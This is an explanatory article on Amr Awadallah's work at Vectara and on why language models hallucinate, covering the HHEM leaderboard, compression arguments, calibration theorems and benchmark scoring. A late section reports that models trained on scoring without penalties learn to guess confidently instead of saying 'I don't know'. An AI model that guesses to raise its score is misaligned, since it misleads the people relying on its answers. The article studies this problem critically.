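# Amr Awadallah on why large language models hallucinate and whether it can be fixed

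## Awadallah's work and the first measurements, to 2023

Amr Awadallah is a computer engineer and entrepreneur. He co-founded Cloudera, which sold software for storing and analysing large amounts of data, and then Vectara, which builds question-answering systems that businesses run on their own documents. He often speaks publicly about hallucination in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported; some writers prefer the word "confabulation". Awadallah believes that hallucination can be reduced but not eliminated, because a model stores its training data in compressed form and produces text by probability. Vectara measures how often models hallucinate, publishes the ranking and sells tools that catch the errors, so he has a financial interest in the question. That is a good reason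 to distinguish his opinions from Vectara's measurements, and both from other researchers' findings.

### From Cloudera to Vectara

Awadallah holds a doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford and worked from 2000 to 2008 at Yahoo, which had bought his first start-up. His team there had a database query that took five days to process one day of click records, as he recalled in Data Science Dojo's *Enterpreunership Journey From Tech Giants To Vectara*. A colleague ran it on a small cluster using Hadoop, free software that splits a job across many machines, and it finished in five minutes. In 2008, Awadallah and three others founded Cloudera to build a business on Hadoop. Cloudera went public in 2017, and two private-equity firms bought it in 2021 for $5.3 billion, according to his Doha Forum speaker biography, *Amr Awadallah*.

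By then he had moved to Google, which he joined in November 2019 as a vice-president in the cloud business. Google had an unreleased chatbot called Meena. Some years later, in an AI Time Journal interview titled *Amr Awadallah, Founder & CEO at Vectara*, he said Meena was as impressive as ChatGPT and had amazed him. Then he noticed that some of its answers sounded accurate but were false. He thought this was tolerable in fiction or marketing but serious in a diagnosis, a contract or a financial statement, and he gives it as his reason for starting Vectara. He was selling a product meant to fix the problem when he gave this account, so it is better evidence of how he explains the company than of what he thought in 2019.

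Vectara came out of stealth in October 2022 as a search company. Its retrieval engine grew out of research that Awadallah's co-founder Amin Ahmad had done at Google on matching texts by meaning instead of by shared keywords. At first the product returned a list of results. In May 2023 Vectara added written answers. Awadallah told VentureBeat, in *Vectara aims to ground generative AI conversational search without hallucinations* (2023), that people no longer wanted a list to read through: "We just want the answer." The change brought the Meena problem into his own product, because written answers, unlike a list of links, contain new sentences that could be false.

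### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, the software adds one of the likely tokens to the text, and the process repeats. No step checks the resulting claim against a record of facts. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.1. If the software draws at random in proportion to those probabilities, about one answer in ten will name Sydney, in a sentence that reads as smoothly as the correct one.

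The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from those weights alone, without a supplied document. Ofer Mendelevitch, a colleague of Awadallah's, explained errors of this kind in a September 2023 conference talk, Vectara's *Why do LLMs Hallucinate?* (2023). In his example, ChatGPT was asked whether the actor Will Smith had ever hit anyone. It replied that no public record suggested he had, although Smith had slapped a comedian on live television at the 2022 Oscars. Mendelevitch said such errors occur because a model produces a highly probable response whether or not its weights hold the answer, and because most developers had not trained their models to say "I don't know". Another cause, he said, is that the weights may hold an answer that came from fiction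 or somebody's opinion.

A model can also make mistakes when it is given the right text. A grounded hallucination is a statement that the source text given to the model does not support. Simon Hughes, a researcher at Vectara, gave several examples from Google's PaLM models. One source passage reported that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house" and arrested a man. PaLM's summary called them cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000. Cannabis is a reasonable guess and the sum has no basis in the text, but both count as hallucinations because neither is in the passage. In another case, the article described the actor Mark Wahlberg as a fan of the boxer Manny Pacquiao, but the model's summary said Pacquiao was a fan of Wahlberg.

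A grounded hallucination, meaning a claim the source doesn't support, may still be true. If the source itself is mistaken, a faithful summary will repeat the mistake and still count as free of hallucinations.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Vectara's product rests on a bet that errors of the grounded kind are rarer and easier to catch. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Vectara called "grounded generation", turns a question to the model's memory into a reading task. It has three steps:

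1. A search engine looks through a collection of documents, cut beforehand into short passages, and finds those closest in meaning to the user's question.
2. The software adds those passages to the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the question. As SiliconANGLE noted in *Generative AI search platform Vectara raises $28M to reduce 'hallucinations'* (2023), this takes the place of training the model on the company's documents.
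3. The model writes an answer from the passages and cites them, so that a reader can check.

Awadallah compares the method to a student rereading the textbook the day before a chemistry exam. It can fail during the search as well as when the model reads the results. Mendelevitch warned that if the search misses the right passage, the model lacks the text it needs, and if the search returns wrong passages, they add noise. Vectara therefore added a separate model after the third step to compare the answer with the retrieved passages and score it. Awadallah likens this model to a magazine's fact-checker.

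### The first leaderboard

On 6 November 2023 Vectara released that checker as the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), together with a ranking of other companies' models. Hughes described both in Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. HHEM is itself a small language model, with 184 million parameters, that his team trained to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source. It scores each summary from 0 (hallucinated) to 1 (consistent), and Vectara recommends 0.5 as the dividing line, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

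For the ranking, Hughes took about a thousand documents of varying length, most of them published news articles, and had eleven models summarise each one. He prompted them to stick to the passage and cover its core information concisely. HHEM then scored the summaries, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that fail. Some models refused certain articles, usually because they mentioned violence or pornography, so Hughes computed the rates only on documents that every model had summarised. Abstention, or declining to answer, therefore did not directly affect a model's rate.

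The table gives the results as of 1 November 2023. Its last column is the hallucination rate divided by the average length.

| Model | Answer rate | Hallucination rate | Average summary (words) | Failed summaries per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 3.0% | 81 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.6% | 3.5% | 84 | 4.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.9% | 5.1% | 85 | 6.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.6% | 5.6% | 120 | 4.7 |
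| Llama 2 13B | 99.8% | 5.9% | 82 | 7.2 |
| Cohere-Chat | 98.0% | 7.5% | 74 | 10.1 |
| Cohere | 99.8% | 8.5% | 60 | 14.2 |
| Claude 2 | 99.3% | 8.5% | 88 | 9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 9.4% | 96 | 9.8 |
| PaLM | 92.4% | 12.1% | 36 | 33.4 |
| PaLM-Chat | 88.8% | 27.2% | 221 | 12.3 |

The rate is the share of summaries with at least one invented detail, so a model that writes longer summaries has more chances to fail. PaLM-Chat's summaries averaged 221 words and GPT-4's averaged 81. Given one sentence about the Bollywood stunt director Veeru Devgan, PaLM-Chat returned a paragraph on his family and career, including a film that another man directed. PaLM-Chat failed nine times as often as GPT-4 per summary but only about three times as often per word, and plain PaLM, whose summaries were very short, had the worst per-word rate. The per-word measure favors wordier models because it counts a summary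 with several inventions only once. Still, a good part of the gap between GPT-4's 3 percent and PaLM-Chat's 27 percent came from the difference in length.

HHEM was also imperfect, as Hughes acknowledged. On one standard collection of test summaries, it reached a balanced accuracy of 76 percent. This is the average of the share of faithful summaries it passed and the share of unfaithful ones it caught, so random guessing would score 50. That was the best result among the five detectors he compared, though he had tuned the pass-fail threshold to each data set to get it. Errors of this size cast little doubt on a ranking that puts PaLM-Chat below GPT-4, but they matter when comparing the top models. If the detector wrongly failed 2 percent of faithful summaries, a model that never invented anything would get a rate of 2 percent, and most of GPT-4's 3.0 percent would be false alarms. The half-point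 gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is therefore too small to mean much.

The press repeated the numbers without these conditions. Jones (2024), in *It's time to get serious about AI hallucinations*, cited a New York Times report for the claim that ChatGPT made up facts "3% of the time" and PaLM 27 percent. Hughes had measured the share of flawed summaries when the model was given the article in its prompt and told to add nothing. His figures don't show how often the same models erred when they answered from what they had learned in training, which is how most people were using chatbots in 2023.

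### The dispute over a fix

The leaderboard appeared while people were arguing about whether hallucination could be fixed. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says 'hallucination problems' still plague A.I. tech* (Daniel, 2023) reported in April 2023 that Pichai had called hallucination an unsolved problem and admitted he did not know why it happened. In June, Ganesh Bagler, an Indian computer scientist, asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about the problem on a campus in Delhi. Bagler had been using AI to invent recipes, where one hallucinated ingredient can ruin a dish. Altman expected to get the problem "to a much, much better place" within "a year and a half, two years", after which people would no longer be talking about it. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*, contrasted his answer with that of Emily Bender, a linguist at the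 University of Washington, who said "This isn't fixable."

Bender's argument starts from the loop described above. A language model represents how likely different strings of words are, so it makes things up every time it generates text, and when the result is correct, "that is by chance". She allowed that developers could tune models to be right more often, but she expected the remaining errors to be mostly about obscure matters, where readers are least likely to notice them.

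Altman and Bender were closer than the headline made them look. Altman promised a much lower rate, not zero, and Bender conceded that the rate could fall. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which makes Claude, took nearly the same position, saying that models predict the next word and "there will be some rate at which the model does that inaccurately." Altman and Bender disagreed about whether a low rate would be good enough for the uses companies had in mind, which depends on the use. Vectara's numbers are evidence against Bender on one point. If correctness were chance in the ordinary sense, it would be hard to explain why GPT-4 stayed faithful to 97 percent of the documents and PaLM-Chat to 73 percent. Training clearly affects the rate. The numbers don't refute her warning about errors that readers fail to notice, which a leaderboard of news summaries cannot test.

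The same November, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala made a mathematical version of the pessimistic case. They argued that any calibrated language model will hallucinate, as reported in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match real frequencies, so that things it rates at 10 percent turn out true about a tenth of the time. According to Kalai, in *When calibration goes awry*, the first stage of training pushes models towards calibration, and the resulting rate of hallucination varies by subject according to the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of items that occur exactly once in the data by the total number of observations. If 200 of 1,000 recorded birthdays belong to people whom the data mention only once, about 20 percent of the birthdays one might come across next are probably missing from the data, and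 a calibrated model will fill such gaps with plausible dates. For references to academic papers, however, the estimate is small, so the theorem does not explain why chatbots were notorious for inventing them. Kalai took the analysis to suggest ways of reducing hallucination. It applies to parametric knowledge, not to the reading task in RAG.

### What Awadallah forecast

In May 2023, before he had a leaderboard, Awadallah was already attributing hallucination to the model's compression of a vast amount of information, according to VentureBeat's paraphrase. He set out this argument at length the following year.

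He also made a forecast on a podcast episode, AI and the Future of Work's *Amr Awadallah, CEO of Vectara and co-founder of Cloudera* (2023), which Dan Turchin, the head of the software company PeopleReign, released on 13 November 2023. The episode notes list how "grounded search" will fix the hallucination problem as a topic, but that wording is the programme's and should not be quoted as Awadallah's. His own words, in the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Amr Awadallah on AI development timeline*, were nearly as bold. Speaking as "a betting person", he thought that "all of these problems will be solved" by the end of the following year, meaning hallucination, bias and copyright, though he then gave copyright a couple more years. He also predicted "very very good solutions" to hallucination within about a year and a half, which suggests that he and Turchin recorded the conversation around the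 middle of 2023. Whether they recorded it then or in November, the deadline is the end of 2024.

His stated reason was that programmers could now work 10 to 100 times faster with the help of AI. This is a weak argument for the conclusion. Faster programming helps with a problem that more engineering can finish off, and compression, as he had explained it to VentureBeat, does not look like one. Nor did he attach a number to his forecast. (He did propose an "antivirus of facts" in the same interview, a display that would show the probability that a speaker is trying to manipulate the listener. CEOInterviews' *Amr Awadallah on AI propaganda* makes clear that he had human propaganda in mind, not the errors of models.)

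Awadallah's forecast of "very good solutions" was loose enough that GPT-4's 3 percent hallucination rate might have met it before the episode came out. His other phrasing, that the problem would be "solved", was testable and proved wrong. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Vectara measured rates of 1.5 percent for GPT-4o and 2.4 percent for o1, both newer OpenAI models, but these are not directly comparable with the 2023 figures because Vectara had since replaced its detector. In the same report, less than five months after his deadline, Awadallah said that language models "still fall distressingly short" of the accuracy that finance, healthcare and law require.

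## 2024: the argument from lossy compression

In April 2024 Awadallah gave Scientific American a fuller account of why language models hallucinate. To become fluent, he said, models train on orders of magnitude more data than they can store, so they have to compress it. When they cannot recall something exactly, "they make up stuff and fill in the blanks." A larger model could store more, but Awadallah said that models already operated at the edge of computing capacity and that larger ones would be slower, cost more and do more environmental harm.

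Datanami, a trade publication about data technology, reported a stronger version of the argument. Awadallah said hallucination was unavoidable because of how models are designed and because of a fundamental limit on data compression, the "Shannon Information Theorem". BigDATAwire's *Can We Learn to Live with AI Hallucinations?* (2025) paraphrased him as saying that models compress text beyond a limit of 12.5 percent, enter a "lossy compression zone" and lose perfect recall.

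If the obstacle to a larger model is cost, it will shrink as computing gets cheaper. A mathematical limit would remain, though it may apply to something other than truthfulness.

### Shannon's limit and the 12.5 percent figure

Compression is lossless when a computer can rebuild the original exactly, as with a zip file. Lossy compression saves more space by permanently discarding some detail. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, the Princeton researcher Henry Conklin gives the example of a phone photo that takes up 25 megabytes as raw pixels and 3 as a JPEG, with no difference a casual viewer would notice.

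In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that there is a limit to how far data can be compressed without loss, and that the limit depends on how predictable the data are. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a symbol of probability *p*, so likely symbols take few bits and unlikely ones take many. The average over all symbols is the entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, and no lossless code can use fewer bits per symbol on average. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.1. Recording that the text continues with "Canberra" takes about 0.3 bits, and recording "Sydney" takes about 3.3.

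A good predictor of text is therefore a good compressor. Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that one can build a compressor from any next-token predictor, and a predictor from any compressor whose codes preserve the order of the originals, with nearly the same error. Such a compressor can restore the text exactly because it stores a code that identifies the actual token at each step. A chatbot has only the weights, which give the likely next token, and no stored code to identify the one that came next in the original text.

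The 12.5 percent figure probably comes from Shannon's later work on English. He had people guess a text letter by letter and estimated from their guesses that English carries about 1 bit of information per character (Teahan and Cleary, 1996, *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*). An ordinary text file uses 8 bits per letter, and one eighth is 12.5 percent. BigDATAwire gives the figure without explaining it, so this derivation is an inference from the matching numbers.

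If the inference is right, 12.5 percent is an estimate for only one kind of text. Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, which would put the limit between 7.5 and 16 percent. Training data also contain computer code, other languages and many near-copies of the same page, and each has its own entropy.

### How much text a model can hold

The argument holds only if the training text is far too big to fit in the model even after the best possible lossless compression. The table shows the calculation for a model with 405 billion weights trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of the largest open models of 2024.

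| Quantity | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, uncompressed | 15.6 trillion tokens × 4 bytes | 62 TB |
| Smallest lossless copy, at 1 bit per character | 12.5% of 62 TB | 7.8 TB |
| Weights as stored on disk | 405 billion × 16 bits | 0.81 TB |
| Measured capacity for memorizing | 405 billion × 3.6 bits | 0.18 TB |

The figure of 4 bytes per token is based on an average of four characters of English per token. Conklin's description of the raw data as "tens of terabytes" agrees with the result. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put 15 trillion tokens at only about 7 terabytes. That is half a byte per token, which is too little for plain text but close to the size of the text if compressed to Shannon's limit.

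The last row of the table is based on an experiment by Morris and colleagues. They trained small models on strings of random tokens because a model can often guess a sentence of real text it has never stored. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so any success at predicting them had to come from memory. The researchers knew exactly how many bits of information each data set held. As they enlarged the data sets, the amount a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (in effect, per weight). Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of a weight's bits do not store memorized data.

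The constant is not universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different family of small models that had to memorize random labels. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their figure to a model with 405 billion is a long extrapolation.

Awadallah's first premise, that a model cannot remember everything, is still correct by a wide margin. Even if English carried only 0.6 bits per character, a lossless copy of the text would need 4.7 terabytes, almost six times the size of the weights on disk and about 26 times the measured capacity.

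The same arithmetic applies to his reply about larger models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model would need about 17 trillion weights to hold the text at 1 bit per character, 43 times as many as in the example. Such a model would be extremely expensive to run, but consistent with Shannon's theorem. A disk can store 7.8 terabytes cheaply and exactly, which is a good reason to look facts up with RAG instead of enlarging the model.

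### What a model needs to keep

A model can lose perfect recall of its training text and still keep the facts in it. Thousands of web pages mention that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but a model needs to store the fact only once. Some correct answers need no stored fact. As Morris and colleagues point out, a model can add two numbers without having seen that sum before.

The measured capacity in the example comes to about 1.5 trillion bits. If a fact took 100 bits, that would be enough for about 15 billion facts, though grammar, style and reasoning also use some of the capacity. We therefore can't infer much about how many questions a model can answer correctly from a limit on storing text word for word.

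Discarding detail is also part of how models learn. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models memorized particular passages until their capacity was full. With more data, the models memorized less specific detail and began to learn reusable patterns.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, studied the process in larger models. They estimated how much information a model's representations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a text, keep about the tokens already read and how much they carry about the tokens to come. An ideal compression keeps only the information about the past that helps to predict the future. During the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, the representations first took in more information and then slowly lost the part that did not help with prediction. Models with fewer than 7 billion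 parameters struggled to discard this unhelpful information. Across six families of open models, models closer to the ideal tended to score higher on six benchmarks.

This is good evidence that training is a form of lossy compression, as Awadallah holds. It also counts against treating the loss of information itself as the defect, because the models that compressed best generally performed better. However, Conklin and colleagues measured how models represent text while processing it, so their results do not show which facts the weights retain.

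Models are most likely to lose rare facts. Training keeps what helps to predict text, and a fact that appears in four documents out of billions helps very little. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) describes an experiment in which Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented personal profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, reached only about 40 percent accuracy on people who appeared four times in the data. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. This fits Emily Bender's expectation that the remaining errors would concentrate in obscure subjects.

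The models in that experiment wrote grammatical profiles with false details about the people they had failed to memorize, and Awadallah's argument does not explain why. Missing information explains why a model lacks the details, but the model could still leave a blank. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala noted that a model that always said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. "Fill in the blanks" accurately describes what models do, but this behavior does not follow from Shannon's theorem.

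### Why inventing can beat forgetting

Guo and Li observe that "compression causes errors" doesn't explain why the errors take the form they do. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best use of limited memory involves confident false beliefs.

Their model has a huge collection of plausible claims, and a small, randomly chosen set of them are facts. As with telephone numbers, nothing about a claim reveals whether it is true, so a system can recognize a fact only if it has memorized it. They also assume a closed world, in which every claim outside the known set counts as false. This sets their result apart from Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which is about true facts missing from the training data. In Guo and Li's setting, a system can go wrong even if it has seen every fact.

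Given a claim, the system returns a confidence *x* between 0 and 1. The penalty is −ln *x* if the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − *x*) if it is not, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. Guo and Li ask how many bits of memory per fact the system needs to keep its average penalties below chosen levels. As facts become a vanishing share of all claims, this number approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between the scores for facts and the scores for non-facts.

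The best system under such a penalty gives every fact the same high confidence, though one would expect it to be unsure about many claims and certain about few. It gives most non-facts a confidence of zero and the remaining fraction, *q*, the same high confidence as the facts. This requires log₂(1/*q*) bits of memory per fact. With 10 bits per fact, about one false claim in a thousand passes as true; with 20 bits, about one in a million does.

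Suppose a guard must recognize 10,000 valid identity numbers of 13 digits but has little paper. He writes down a short code, or fingerprint, computed from each number and admits anyone whose number produces a code on the list. Every valid number passes, but so do some invalid ones whose codes match. If he then loses half his paper, he can drop half the people from the list or shorten all the codes. Dropping people would turn away half of the valid visitors, while shortening the codes to cut the memory per person from 20 bits to 10 would raise the rate of false admissions from one in a million to one in a thousand. On average, shortening the codes does much less damage.

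There are 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers, so even one in a thousand is 10 billion false numbers that the guard cannot tell from the 10,000 real ones. Raising the confidence threshold does not help in the optimal system, since a threshold strict enough to exclude any of these false claims would also exclude every fact. For systems that either accept or reject each claim, Guo and Li show that, with memory fixed, accepting fewer false claims means rejecting more facts.

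They tested the prediction by training tiny transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. A noticeable share of the false strings scored as high as the real ones. In the version with one parameter per string, the learned scores used about 12 percent more information than the theoretical minimum for the same error rates. Guo and Li then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained language model, on 10,000 random identity numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). Across twelve runs, the excess was 14 to 22 percent. The trained models thus came close to the theoretical optimum, which itself includes hallucinations.

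This is the best support for Awadallah's argument, and it supplies the step he left out, but its assumptions limit how far it applies. The theorem assumes that facts have no patterns, and many do. For example, a model that has never read where a French physicist was born can make a good guess at the country. The theorem also concerns a system that judges claims given to it, whereas a chatbot writes its own.

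It also doesn't mean that every model of finite size must make errors. Guo and Li find that the memory needed to eliminate false acceptances grows without limit as the number of possible claims grows to infinity. For 10,000 identity numbers out of 10 trillion, a perfect list takes about 31 bits per number, or 39 kilobytes in all. But training seldom gives rare facts that much memory. Guo and Li argue that memory goes first to language and reasoning because they reduce the training penalty more, and that the last few errors take the most memory to remove.

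### A proof that does not depend on compression

The article that carried Awadallah's explanation in April 2024 also reported a proof that hallucination is inevitable. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) imagined a world in which every question has one correct answer, given by a function *f* that a computer can calculate. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however long it trains, it gets at least one question wrong. They made no assumption about memory.

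The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List every model, at every stage of its training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on.
2. List every possible question as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than what h₀ answers, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ answers, and continue down the list.

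Each model is now wrong about at least one question. The third step can be changed slightly so that the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed so far. Every model is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

The reasoning is valid, but the correct answers in this world are defined to make the models wrong. The same construction would make any question-answering program wrong, including one that looks up its answers in a perfect encyclopedia. The definition of hallucination is also much wider than the usual one, because it includes "I don't know" whenever that is not the correct answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that the proof appeared to be accurate but was too broad to explain much about why particular confabulations happen. He added that models hallucinate even on simple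 requests, where a limit on what computers can learn is irrelevant.

The proof also doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong. A model could be wrong about infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, a reply by Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), suggests as much in its title. Awadallah's argument is less rigorous than the proof by Xu and colleagues but more informative, because it predicts that errors should be common for rare facts and that more memory, or a document to read from, should reduce them.

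### Errors with the source in view

Supplying the document removes the storage problem, as Guo and Li point out in favor of RAG, because the model no longer depends on its own limited memory. Yet models still make mistakes about text they are given, as PaLM did with Pacquiao and Wahlberg. Shannon's limit and the 12.5 percent figure don't apply to that kind of error, although compression may also make a model an imperfect reader.

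Scientific American mentioned the lowest hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard, 3 to 5 percent, in the same paragraph as Awadallah's account of compression. The leaderboard measures only grounded hallucinations, so those rates are not evidence for or against the compression argument.

Awadallah himself later explained the two kinds of error differently. In *How do you fact-check an AI?*, a 2025 episode of The Stack Overflow Podcast, he said models were more likely to hallucinate when they relied on knowledge stored in their parameters. He attributed the errors that remain when a model has the facts in its prompt to the probabilistic way neural networks compute their output. That year, Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post asked him whether developers could ever eliminate hallucinations. He replied, "Not with the current transformer architecture," and again gave probability as the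 reason.

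## 2025: a predicted floor of 0.5 percent

In an interview recorded in March 2025 and released by The Stack Overflow Podcast on 11 April, Awadallah said the best models had reached grounded hallucination rates of 0.8 to 0.9 percent and would level off around 0.5 percent. "I don't think we'll be able to beat the 0.5%," he added. Unlike his 2023 forecast, this one included a number that could be tested. About three months later he sounded less sure, telling Turing Post (2025) that "maybe" the rate would fall that far.

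| Date | Figure | What it describes | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 3 to 5% | Lowest rates on Vectara's leaderboard, as Scientific American gave them | Measurement |
| March 2025 | about 5% | Best models of 2024 | Recollection |
| March 2025 | 0.8 to 0.9% | Best models at the time | Measurement |
| March 2025 | around 0.5% | The floor | Forecast |
| Mid-2025 | 10 to 20% | ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 | Recollection |
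| Mid-2025 | about 1% | Advanced models, including Vectara's | Measurement, rounded |
| Mid-2025 | "maybe" 0.5% | Future models | Forecast |

Awadallah's recollections probably exaggerate the improvement. Vectara had no leaderboard when ChatGPT appeared, and GPT-3.5 scored 3.5 percent on its first one, a year later. GPT-4's 3.0 percent in 2023 was already below the 5 percent he remembered for the best models of 2024.

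He named Gemini 2.0 and o3 as the two leaders of March 2025. OpenAI did not release o3 until April, so he probably meant the smaller o3-mini. Vectara later measured a hallucination rate of 6.8 percent for o3 itself, according to The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article.

On the podcast, Awadallah explained a 5 percent rate as one wrong token in every 20, but the leaderboard's rate is the share of summaries that contain errors. An 80-word summary has roughly 100 tokens, so if each flawed summary had one wrong token, a 5 percent rate would mean one wrong token in 2,000. If one token in 20 were wrong and the errors fell at random, fewer than 1 summary in 100 would be free of errors.

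The meaning of the forecast also depends on the length of text to which the 0.5 percent applies. Awadallah told Turing Post that people could live with reviewing a doubtful sentence in a 20-page report if this happened only 0.5 percent of the time. Such a report might run to 10,000 words, as long as 125 summaries of 80 words each. If each 80-word passage had an independent 0.5 percent chance of containing an invention, 47 percent of the reports would contain at least one.

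### Probability does not set a floor

Awadallah expected a floor because language models are probabilistic. Developers can train them to stick to the facts, he said, but "every now and then there will still be something off."

Awadallah is right in a narrow sense. The formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so software that draws at random can always pick a wrong one. But training can make the probability of a wrong token very small. Suppose that at each of a summary's 100 tokens the wrong choices have a combined probability of ε. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰. If ε is 1 in 20,000, the result is about 0.5 percent; if ε is one in a million, it is about 0.01 percent. Both systems are probabilistic, and Awadallah's argument gives no reason to predict a floor of 0.5 percent rather than 0.01 percent.

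Developers can also remove the randomness by having the software always choose the most likely token. In the earlier example, where "Canberra" had a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.1, this would eliminate the wrong answers. But if the model had given "Sydney" the higher probability, the answer would be wrong every time. So what the model has learned matters more than whether the software chooses tokens at random.

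Awadallah did not explain in either interview how he arrived at the 0.5 percent figure. He seems to have extrapolated it from the leaderboard, where he saw a plateau. That plateau could come from HHEM's false alarms, which also made top models harder to compare in 2023. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 200 faithful summaries would produce a measured hallucination rate of 0.5 percent even for a model that never hallucinated.

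### An exam without penalties

In 2025, Awadallah also attributed hallucinations to incentives. He told The Stack Overflow Podcast that developers build most models for consumers and reward them for answering as many questions as possible, because "I don't know" makes a model look bad. He compared this to a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where students who are stuck guess at random.

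That September, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues made the same comparison in the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and worked out the mathematics. They distinguished pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from post-training, in which developers adjust its behavior.

For pretraining, they extended Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem about calibrated models to cover questions and abstentions. Their starting point is that producing valid statements is harder than recognizing them. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of false output then obeys

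error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid and their total probability in its training text.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong responses, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudged 10 percent of the test statements, at least 19 percent of its answers about birthdays would be false. Unlike Awadallah's account, the proof does not depend on the transformer architecture or on next-word prediction, so the same bound would apply to a different architecture that learned to match the same distribution of text.

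The bound weakens when δ is large, and post-training can make it large. Kalai and his co-authors therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. As a counterexample, they describe a system with a calculator and a database of answers that says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can't answer most of what people ask a chatbot. The practical difficulty is how many answers a system has to withhold to avoid errors.

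They argue that post-training has not removed the guessing because of how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

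They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, a guess is worth on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the average value of a guess under four penalties. Abstaining always scores zero, so guessing scores higher on average wherever the entry is positive.

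| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how ordinary scoring discourages a method that reduces hallucinations. They asked four leading models 4,326 short factual questions. With the method, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed and abstained if they did not. For GPT-5, the scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44 percent to 14 percent, while correct answers fell from 49 percent to 42. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would therefore give GPT-5 a lower score when it used the method.

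Without the double check, all four models scored below zero even when the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

Some news outlets, such as The Decoder in *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, treated the 2025 paper as proof that hallucination is permanent. heise's *OpenAI Paper* quoted OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100 percent" because some questions have no answer. This is true of accuracy, but a model that answers such a question with "I don't know" has not hallucinated.

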